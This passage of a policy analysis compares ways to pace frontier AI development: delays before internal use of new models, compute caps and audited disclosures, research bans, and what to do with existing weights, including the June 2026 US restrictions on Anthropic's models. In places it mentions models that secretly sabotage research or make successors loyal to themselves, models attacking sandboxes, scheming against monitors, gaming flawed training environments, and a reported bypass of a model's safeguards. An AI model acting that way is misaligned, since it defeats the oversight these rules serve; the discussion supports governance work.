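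Suppose a developer finishes model A on day 0, B on day 30, C on day 60 and D on day 90, and a rule makes it wait 60 days before using each one for capabilities research. Its researchers get A on day 60, when C is finished, and B on day 90, when D is finished. They are always two generations behind the newest model, but they still get a better model every 30 days, as they did before the rule.

Employees would notice the wait most at the start. If the rule took effect on day 0, they would have to keep their current model until day 60, using it for 90 days instead of the usual 30. Monthly upgrades would then resume 60 days behind schedule. The delay would grow somewhat after that, because each new generation would be built with help from weaker models than would have been available without the rule.

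How much this slows research depends on how much better the newest model is than the one two generations back. If the newest model would make research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the older one makes it 1.8 times as fast, then waiting makes research 10% slower. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause only about four months' delay, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind.

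The table shows how many generations behind the newest model research runs, on average, if a developer finishes models at regular intervals.

| Wait | New model every 60 days | New model every 30 days | New model every 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 days | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 months | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |

A 30-day interval between new models is plausible, since Anthropic had unreleased models from August, September and November. If AI help shortened the interval to 15 days, a 60-day wait would put research four generations behind. The best argument for a wait measured in calendar days is that it slows research most when progress is fastest. With a 14-day wait and a new model every 30 days, by contrast, researchers have the newest model for 16 of every 30 days.

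### When the clock starts

A wait that begins "after training" needs a definition of when training ends, because developers keep adjusting a model's weights for as long as they find it useful. If the wait starts when pretraining ends, 14 days could pass before post-training has given the model most of its skills, and evaluators would have tested a much weaker model than the one researchers then use. If the wait starts only with the final version, a developer that keeps refining its model can argue for months about which version is final.

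annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would give every checkpoint its own clock. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of those exact weights, and files it with an auditor. It may not use the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days later, perhaps 10 at first and rising to as many as 90. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one on file without ever holding the weights.

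In this version, the developer may keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered also barring the developer from training the next checkpoint during that time, but rejected the idea because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers would also keep finding better algorithms while training was stopped, and could use them all at once when it resumed.

The filing rule delays the use of repaired models. If testers discover on day 8 that a model hides its mistakes, and the developer trains it not to, the corrected model has a new hash and must wait another ten days. A developer in a hurry may therefore leave a small fault unfixed. One remedy, which annawang mentions, is to credit the new checkpoint with the time a sufficiently similar one has already waited, but someone would then have to decide what counts as similar.

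### Which models have to wait

Amodei would apply the waiting period to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the terms must also specify which earlier model a new one is compared with. If it is the previous model, a developer can avoid the wait by improving in small steps. Suppose the threshold is 5 points on some index and the last model to complete a wait scored 100. If the developer then trains a model that scores 103 and another that scores 106, neither has to wait, because each is only 3 points better than the one before. annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the model that scores 106 would have to wait.

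annawang also treats a model's checkpoints as a family. As soon as any one of them is substantially more capable than the last cleared model, the whole family has to wait. This prevents a developer from registering an early, weak checkpoint and claiming that the strong one is merely an update. A developer that wrongly says its model is not covered would pay a penalty, which annawang leaves to be determined. A minimum level of capability would keep the rule from applying to harmless small models.

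How much time a wait gains also depends on whether it covers small updates. Lifland calculated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every incremental improvement. If only occasional big releases had to wait, researchers could keep using better models in the meantime, and the delay would presumably be shorter.

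A hash also can't detect gains that don't change the weights. A developer could give a cleared model better tools, or run a thousand copies of it together, and get much more research out of it without filing anything. To cover these gains, the terms would have to require evaluators to retest the whole system whenever it changes substantially.

Distilled copies raise a similar problem. Amodei's wording appears to forbid a waiting model from writing examples that train its successor, because that would help improve a future model. But a developer could also use those examples to train a small research assistant. If the assistant were generally more capable than the last cleared model, it would need its own wait. An assistant that was excellent at designing experiments and poor at everything else might stay below that threshold. The safest clause would probably give a copy the same remaining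 wait as the model whose outputs it learned from.

Enforcing that clause requires good records, and Dean and Larsen, who proposed limits on the computing power that goes into capabilities research, have designed a log that would help. Their *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) has companies record each internal use of a model, including which model ran, who ran it, whether the output feeds into training, and which research jobs the model launched. An auditor could then look for any capabilities work that followed the use of a waiting model. annawang's rule would be simpler to check, because any use outside safety testing would be a violation. Under Anthropic's narrower rule, the auditor also has to judge what each piece of work was for.

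### Exemptions, and what evaluators do with the time

Emergencies are the hardest case for a fixed wait. Suppose a model is causing harm in the world, and its developer has finished a corrected version that could help stop it. In annawang's version, the auditor could authorise early use of that one named checkpoint, only to respond to that incident, and a standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Without such limits, a developer could keep citing an urgent security problem to use every new model immediately. Amodei's outline lets an agency lengthen the wait, so a drafter would need to decide separately whether anyone may shorten it.

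Evaluators need the waiting period because other parts of Amodei's proposed law would give them work to do. Companies would have to assess the risks from a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security before using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test it, and the government could block its internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A waiting period makes it harder to treat these steps as a formality while the model is already in use.

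annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model remembers what it did earlier. A 14-day wait is too short for testers to watch three weeks of continuous agent work, but they don't need 90 days to find out whether a model attacks its sandbox in the first hour. Combining a fixed minimum wait with a list of tests would cover both cases, although a developer might drag out the tests if it didn't want to learn the results.

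### Capping the ability of models used for research

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stronger limit in August, before either of Amodei's essays. It would cap the capability of any model that a company may use to automate AI research. Their best guess was that companies should be allowed to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If a company finished training a new model every 30 days, its automated research would use models nine generations behind the newest.

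The nine-month gap before a new model could be used in research was meant partly to slow progress and partly to prevent sabotage. A model that can secretly interfere with research could make its successor loyal to itself, and keeping it out of research for longer gives people more time to discover what it can do. During the gap, evaluators would study models far more capable than any being used to build new ones.

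In November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defined these rules more clearly. elifland is Lifland's LessWrong username. Under a deployment lag, companies must use models that are at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than the ones they had that many months ago. Under a freeze, they pick a level of capability and use nothing above it for AI research.

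A strict age limit would stop a company from using a new model that was cheaper to run and no more capable than an old one. The alternative wording of the lag, which compares capabilities, would allow it, but someone would have to measure those capabilities reliably. A freeze depends on that measurement even more, because any mistake in setting the level stays in place until someone changes it. But a freeze is the only one of these rules under which the models that do research don't improve over time, because it stops the monthly upgrades entirely.

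elifland and romeo think a cap on research computing is similarly good or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze has lasting structural benefits. In August Lifland and colleagues had recommended choosing between a capability cap and minimum shares of computing for customers and safety. That the same forecaster moved from choosing one to preferring both within about three months is a reason to treat any ranking of these designs as provisional.

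### Requiring public release first

Patel likes Amodei's waiting period but would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before the company uses it to build its successor. Brinton proposes a simpler rule, that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, but accepts that this alone wouldn't slow progress enough.

Under either rule, a company couldn't keep its best model for itself, and outsiders could look for the model's faults. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is certainly too dangerous to build its successor, because trusting it with that work requires solving every problem that release does, and possibly more. The argument works well for misalignment, since a company shouldn't let a model write training code if nobody can tell whether it is deceiving its users.

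The case for limiting internal use is weaker when the concern is misuse. A model may be honest and still be too dangerous to release because it knows how to make a pathogen and some users will trick it into telling them. A few hundred vetted employees pose much less of that risk. Patel replies that if monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch rogue agents in a data centre either. That is a fair warning about weak monitoring, but catching a determined user is a different problem from catching a scheming model, and a company could be better at one than the other.

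The public-release condition might also push companies to rush releases, since the 90 days wouldn't begin until the model was out. Patel would let them build safeguards first, but that work would delay their own researchers' use of the model. The condition could also help foreign rivals, if researchers in a country outside the agreement could use a model while its developer was still waiting to use it. To prevent this, Patel would have released models refuse to help with frontier AI research, which would work only as long as users couldn't get around the refusals.

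### The argument over 14 days

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude take us to the point where nobody can stop AI from taking control, and research stands still during each wait, Anthropic's promise delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers those assumptions generous. Research continues during each wait because the previous model keeps doing it, and Gould and Bostock's model gives a delay of only 37 days.

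Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that a less careful company would take the lead will reject this reasoning. But even on Amodei's view, a 14-day wait is a weak test of the legislation, because he wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long.

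Supporters make a smaller claim for the 14-day delay. Lifland, who wants a wait longer than 60 to 90 days, calls Anthropic's commitment "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for the technique. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work immediately on the next generation. The delay may therefore be more useful for checking the model than for slowing research, since evaluators could find a serious fault before the model works on its successor.

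Amodei has another reason to try a waiting period at Anthropic alone. He argues in the essay that good practices spread because people who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Rivals would adopt a waiting period this way only if they believed it was tolerable. Anthropic could help by publishing how often its staff asked to use a model during its waiting period, how it decided which work was exempt, and how much its research slowed.

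## Limiting research and drawing the line around safety work

A waiting period keeps the newest model out of research, but people working with an older model can still look for better ways to train the next one. Much of that search happens in small runs. A team might test a new way of choosing training data on a model a thousand times smaller than the one it hopes to build, and find that the small model learns faster. If a pause has stopped only large training runs, the team can save the method and use it when the pause ends.

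Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang". When training restarts, developers can use all of it at once. Training methods can also leak during the pause. Stealing a model requires copying its weights, a very large file that a company can watch for, but a training method may fit in an email, and researchers who change jobs still know it. Lifland worries that China could steal the unused progress, or that it could spread to other developers, so the companies that paused would have done research for their rivals.

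### Moving chips away from capabilities research

Experiments need chips, so one way to slow research is to limit its chips. Dean and Larsen proposed this in November 2026 in their compute reallocation plan. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift some of that computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work.

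The disclosure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, not only the internal uses of its models, and records how many GPU-hours each one took. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, because some chips are much faster than others. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company estimates how much computing sat idle.
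3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, drawn at random so that bigger projects are more likely to come up.
4. The auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an imaginary company whose capabilities research falls from 64% of its computing to 19%.

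| Use of computing | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | −45 |
| Customer traffic that also feeds training | 2% | 1% | −1 |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% | +32 |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

Customer traffic that the company trains on has its own row in the table, because serving those customers also improves the next model. Dean and Larsen apparently count that traffic towards capabilities, which would explain their totals of 66% and 20%. The 1% in the table is their 20% total minus the 19% for research.

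Of the 46 points that capabilities work gives up, 32 (about 70%) go to customers. Non-capabilities research, which includes safety research, gets 7. That nearly triples it, but it is still not much more than half the size of capabilities research. The plan would therefore turn a research company into something closer to a service company, with a better-funded safety department.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether customers should gain from limits on research. In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to each new capability. Taking computing from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each capability arrives, but leaves the world exposed for longer at each level of capability. With Gan's baseline assumptions, taking computing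 from customers instead, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

This is a good reason not to assume that computing for safety work has to be taken from research. It is weaker evidence against a cap, because the model limits the delay and therefore what slowing research can achieve. Someone who wants a pause mainly for the delay would remove that limit.

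A cap on a share also weakens as the company grows. Going from 64% to 19% cuts capabilities research by a factor of about 3.4. If the company doubled its chips every year, its capabilities research would be back to the original amount of computing after about 21 months, while it still reported 19%. A drafter could prevent this by also limiting the amount of computing or by lowering the share over time. Lifland gives 10% as an example of a cap, while Dean and Larsen use 15% when they estimate that their plan would gain about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

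Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. In a supplement, they argue that their basic method would fail if companies had a strong motive to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six points of total computing, a company reporting 19% might be using 25%. That is a large discrepancy, but 25% is still far below 64%. They would first put the reports under California's SB 53, which already requires frontier companies to publish safety frameworks, and then move them into financial disclosures, where false statements bring liability. A chief executive who had to sign such a report would probably want to check it first.

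The disclosures could be useful even without a cap. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development requires an auditor to know what all of a company's chips are doing, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips nobody is watching. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that can be verified now or in the near future.

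### The research ban in MIRI's draft

Dean and Larsen's cap would allow any kind of research as long as the total stays small. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit training runs worldwide and also forbid some research outright. It restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models on scattered home computers would presumably be restricted on both grounds.

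They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but propose it because better algorithms would steadily undo the limits on computing. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far fewer chips, so a system based on counting chips would miss it. They define AI broadly because an agreement that covered only machine learning would give researchers an incentive to invent something that didn't technically count. They admit that their definition may be too broad and say it should not cover things like spellcheckers.

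The ban is meant to be narrow outside AI and "somewhat broad" within it. Companies could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The coalition's technical body would have a division for research controls, and the body's head could use emergency powers to change both the FLOP limits and the boundary of restricted research. That flexibility is useful when nobody knows where the next advance will come from, but it means a research project could become illegal from one day to the next.

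Research ideas can't be detected through electricity use, so enforcement would have to focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Interviewing 20,000 researchers for two hours each year would take only about twenty full-time interviewers. But the interviews might not catch anyone, since a researcher who is breaking the rules would also lie about it.

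The draft has a second way to catch secret research, which seems stronger. If inspectors comparing a training run with the approved list of techniques found a previously unknown method, that would be evidence of forbidden research. This works only when someone uses the discovery in a monitored run, so it would miss a company that waited to use its discoveries until the agreement collapsed.

### Work that makes models both safer and stronger

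Both designs have to allow safety research, since a pause is meant largely to give people time for it. But a lot of safety research also makes models more capable.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A researcher who can see that a model is planning to deceive someone has found something important for safety. But the same tools can show that a model gets sums wrong because it learned a bad shortcut, and an engineer can then fix the training data and get a more capable model.

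Better training feedback is even harder to classify. When people or other models grade a model's answers during training, bad grading can teach it to fool the grader. Repairing flawed reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards), like those Anthropic connects with some recent incidents, is therefore safety work. But a repaired environment also rewards the model for doing the task rather than for using tricks, which a capabilities team would want too.

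Evaluations may also advance capabilities, though they look safer because a test only measures. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers have to try hard to get its best performance, and the prompts and tools they develop may make it better at other tasks too. *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post, argues that evaluations also give laboratories new scores to raise, and that people love to make numbers go up. This is plausible for a test of general programming skill, but less so for a test of how well a model gives pathogen advice, since few companies want to advertise an improvement there. A drafter could reasonably exempt tests for dangerous skills and count the development of general benchmarks as capabilities work.

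In Gan's model, committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Sorting by purpose, method or computation

The simplest way to separate safety research from capabilities research is by purpose. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this by exempting safety and security work. Purpose is what people usually mean by the distinction, and judging by it lets researchers try new ideas without asking anyone. But if two teams ran the same experiment on training feedback and gave different reasons, an auditor would have to treat them differently. Neither team would need to lie, since most people who repair a training environment at a frontier company could honestly say that they are making the model safer.

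A rule could instead sort research by method. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector compares the code for a training run with the list of approved methods and doesn't have to guess what anyone intended. But any new training method would be off the list until the technical body approved it, whether it was meant to make models honest or smarter. The technical body can grant exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations and other activities its head considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. A safety researcher with an unusual idea would still have to persuade officials from two rival governments before running a large experiment.

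Sorting by computation means leaving small projects alone and examining only large ones. Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) builds this into a definition meant for rules like Dean and Larsen's cap. The paper treats work that uses little computing as negligible, so its classification doesn't matter much. Reviewers can then focus on the few projects that use most of the chips.

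Scher and colleagues disagree because they fear that a sudden advance could come with little warning. Whether to restrict small projects probably depends on how long the pause is supposed to last. Over a year, a company that can't run large experiments will find it hard to turn new ideas into much stronger models, because it can't test them at full size. Over the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind, small discoveries would accumulate, and one of them might be a new approach that needs few chips. A pause of six months or a year can therefore leave small projects alone, but an indefinite one would have to restrict them.

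Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 proposal would avoid having to sort safety research from other research. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research done in the open. Auditors would check that companies published all the code and results from the open work, with limited exceptions, but would not judge whether it was really about safety. A company would have little reason to use this share for other research, since competitors could read the results, and outsiders would notice flagrant abuse.

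Publishing a method removes a company's private advantage, but if the method makes models both safer and stronger, it lets everyone build stronger models, including developers outside the agreement. The percentages also leave only 5% for everything else, and the imaginary company in Dean and Larsen's example has 7% of its computing idle, so the rule would have to count only computing in use.

### Relabelling

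Any exemption for safety work gives companies a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen list this among the attacks that worry them most and point out that it can happen without deliberate deception. A manager whose capabilities work is capped will tend to classify ambiguous projects as safety research.

Their main defence is a strict definition. Computing counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield agree that wrongly counting harmless work as capabilities work is much better than missing work that speeds up progress. They also want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, even when they disagree about how useful a project is.

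Under a cap, this strictness does less damage than it would under a ban. A team that repairs training environments could carry on, but its chips would come out of the company's 19%. It would compete with pure capabilities research for a shrinking budget, and a company in a race would be tempted to cut safety work first. A minimum share for safety doesn't fix this if only work with no effect on capabilities counts toward it. A drafter who considers training feedback important might create a third category for work that serves both safety and capabilities, with its own limit and a requirement to publish.

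The random sample of projects is a stronger check than it looks. If disguised capabilities work takes up a tenth of the computing a company reports as non-capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects drawn in proportion to their computing has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one disguised project. If the disguised work takes up only 2%, the chance falls to about 45%, but the company would face a new draw every two weeks. Someone reading the project's description must then recognise what the project is really for. An auditor who can also see the code and logs would do this better than a member of the public who has only a paragraph.

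If all this proves too difficult, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, for narrow product development, or for both. They say that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their tests for a good definition. They would prefer not to go that far, because companies could not use their remaining chips to improve safety, and customers would lose access to models, and that access spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Lifland and colleagues describe a stopgap in which a government could require companies to spend all their computing on serving customers. Auditors would have very little to argue about, but safety researchers would have no chips. That might be tolerable for a few weeks, but it would make little sense for a year intended for safety research.

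### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some researchers object that dangerous behaviour appears only in strong models, so a limit on making models stronger also limits what anyone can learn about safety. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023, but it has less force now that researchers have misbehaving models to study. Safety researchers would keep access to those models under either the cap or the ban, and would have longer to study each one before the next arrived.

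Companies also hope that strong models will do safety research, and a pause could delay those models. Scher and colleagues accept that this approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now. But they doubt that the first models able to do such research could solve the hardest problems quickly, and more capable models that might do so would be more dangerous to create. Someone would also have to be confident that the models were either trying to help or under control while they worked. Scher and colleagues think each of these is unlikely.

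The objection is strongest when a specific problem can't be reproduced in any existing model. A drafter could allow for that with a narrow exception, in which inspectors approve one training run for a stated experiment and stay on site, and nobody uses the resulting model for anything else. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body authorise runs above the normal limit. But an exception would create a stronger model, with the risks of theft and misuse that the pause was meant to avoid, so applicants should have to show that they can't run the experiment on a weaker one.

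### Universities and other outside researchers

How much a limit would affect universities depends mostly on whether it is a cap or a ban. A cap on the research share of frontier companies wouldn't apply to universities. The MIRI draft would, since it covers everyone in the participating countries, but it allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval. At the costs Scher and colleagues give for larger runs, a run at that threshold would cost roughly $10,000, which is enough computing for many doctoral projects.

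The ban on research is a bigger problem for academics, because it can restrict even work that needs little computing power. A doctoral student who invents a more efficient training method on a handful of chips has done what the ban is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues compare this to the limits governments already place on nuclear and chemical research, and note that the United States restricts the publication of some nuclear work. They want non-invasive checks and acknowledge that governments could abuse a system for tracking researchers, but they argue that letting a private company build superintelligence would concentrate far more power in far fewer hands. That may be true, but students would still need to know whether a thesis is legal, so the agreement would at least need a quick way to get a ruling before the work starts.

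Leaving universities out of a cap, however, would let a company pay one to run its experiments, or rent computing through a partner, and receive the results without adding to its own total. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the attacks that worry them most, and want each disclosure to state that the company isn't using any to get around the cap. A cap could go further and count any computing a company pays for, along with any whose unpublished results it receives first. Academic work that anyone can read would stay outside the limit, but a laboratory working privately for a frontier company would count as part of that company.

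## Deciding what happens to released and stored models

A pause that limits training and research would still leave each developer with the weights of many models it has already trained. Some of these models are on sale, some are older and have few users, and some are finished but nobody outside the company has seen them. Running a model takes far less computation than training one, so a developer barred from training could still do a great deal with the models it has.

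### Six options for a set of weights

If a developer has kept its weights private, it can do anything from carrying on as before to destroying them.

| Option | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep serving customers | None | Misuse, theft, and use of the model to build others | Yes, it can tighten access later |
| Freeze the current version | Gains from further training and new tools | Everything the current version can already do | Yes, immediately |
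| Restrict it to vetted users | Most misuse by strangers | Careless or dishonest partners, internal use, theft | Yes |
| Withdraw it | Misuse by customers | Internal use, theft | Yes |
| Lock the weights away | All use, including by the developer | Theft of both the file and its key, or a decision to unlock it | Yes, if the key survives |
| Delete the weights | Use and theft of the deleted copies | Undeclared copies, and the knowledge of how to train the model again | Only by training again |

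One model can fall under two of these options, because developers offer the same weights in different ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The terms should therefore cover each way of offering a model separately.

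If a freeze covers only the weights, a developer can still make the model more capable by giving it better tools. Freezing the whole product prevents this, but it also stops the developer from repairing the safeguards. A drafter could freeze the weights and tools but let developers add filters at any time.

Locking is the only reversible option that also keeps the developer's own staff from using a model. OpenAI did roughly this when it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype from the Hugging Face breach. In a joint pause, the developer could split the key with an outside auditor, so that neither could open the file alone. But nobody can study a model while it is locked, and safety researchers particularly want to study models that have misbehaved. For that, the two key holders could unlock the model together for approved experiments on isolated machines.

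Deletion is hard to prove because an inspector can watch a company erase a file but can't show that no other copy exists. The company also keeps its code, data and staff, so it can train a similar model when the pause ends. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, training that model after two years would take about a ninth of the original computation. Deletion makes most sense for weights that nobody can guard, and only after evaluators have finished studying them.

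### What the published proposals do about existing models

Most pause proposals leave existing models alone, often without discussing them. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute expected current systems to stay in use, but its letter had no rule for unreleased models that a laboratory had already finished. Alaga and Schuett's five steps don't settle whether a developer must stop customers or its own engineers from using a model that fails its evaluations. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees proposes no terms and doesn't mention existing models.

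Some later designs depend on existing models staying in service. Dean and Larsen's cap and Lifland and colleagues' spending shares both direct chips to serving customers, which would make no sense if a pause also took existing models off the market.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, deals with the question most directly. It would let people keep running existing models, and inspectors would check whether chips were running models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues admit that this is enough only if the pause begins before anyone trains a dangerous model. If using a model could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control use as well as training. Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive, and their framework concentrates on training.

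They wrote that in 2025, and METR's finding about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress suggests that the exception may already apply. Anyone adapting the draft today should probably add controls on running the strongest models.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies' commitments to halt deployment separately from their commitments to halt development. A company could therefore stop deploying models while still developing them, or the reverse. If a joint agreement used only the word "halt", each signatory could choose the meaning that restricted it less.

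### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday afternoon, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer and left its other models running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

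AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal vetting of such models for up to a month before release.

In the letter, officials cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

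Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but if the result is right, the withdrawal removed almost none of the danger described in the report, because people could do the same things with models that were still available.

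A drafter could avoid this by asking what a model adds to the tools people already have. That question comes first in a severity scale for such bypasses that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale also scores how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone else could find it. Without such a scale, a single bypass could be grounds for withdrawing any model. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, so the government's standard would essentially halt all new releases if applied to everyone.

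The government lifted the restrictions in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and ending the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Because the classifier is separate from the model, this repair would have been legal under a freeze on weights but not under a freeze on the whole product.

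The government also wanted commitments from Anthropic about its future conduct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. These are reasonable requests, but they don't establish how good another developer's safeguards would have to be.

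The order's wording also left a gap that matters for a pause. It restricted Anthropic's foreign staff, but the company's American employees could still use the models, even to build their successors. Customers around the world lost access because of one government's decision. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the EU to secure its own AI. If an international pause let one country withdraw everyone's models, other countries would have a reason to build their own.

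OpenAI faced a milder restriction in late June, because its new model wasn't yet on sale. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The most powerful version, Sol, went to about 20 partners that the government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

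OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 more widely within weeks and opposed making government previews permanent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. GPT-5.6 had still not fully launched when Fable 5 came back.

Officials can approve 20 partners one at a time, but not the hundreds of millions of people that Anthropic says had access to Fable. Restricting a popular model to vetted users would therefore be close to withdrawing it. Whoever approves users also decides which businesses get a better model than their competitors, so the terms should set the approval criteria in advance.

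### Developers that held back their own models

In August, OpenAI paused development of its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities and told the government that the release would be late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. OpenAI has since released versions of Astra.

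A company can also reverse its promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February, according to Axios.

According to Amodei, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model", limiting its use while the company kept testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

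These two measures keep finished models away from customers or employees. They are separate from the six-week delay of the next model's pretraining, which postpones a model that doesn't exist yet. News coverage sometimes confused the delay with the other measures. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) mentions a release in its headline, but the article explains that Anthropic had pushed back training.

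Anthropic matched each measure to a particular danger. A better classifier can stop a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack, but it won't do much about a model that acts against the company's wishes while working on its code. Anthropic addresses that danger with monitoring and access controls. A joint agreement could likewise set one condition for release and another for internal use. It would also need to define "general release", since Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners without releasing it generally.

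*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that models should not be held back, because public release lets people find out what they can do and makes society more aware of them. Giving a model to selected safety researchers, policymakers and businesses would bring some of these benefits.

Releasing a model also gives more people the chance to misuse it. The author accepts this but considers the risk of catastrophe from misuse quite low for models as capable as Mythos. That judgement may not apply to the models Anthropic held back in November, since the company decided its own filters weren't good enough for them. The essay's argument is strongest when the developer keeps using the model, so a drafter who halts releases should also limit internal use.

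### Weights that anyone can download

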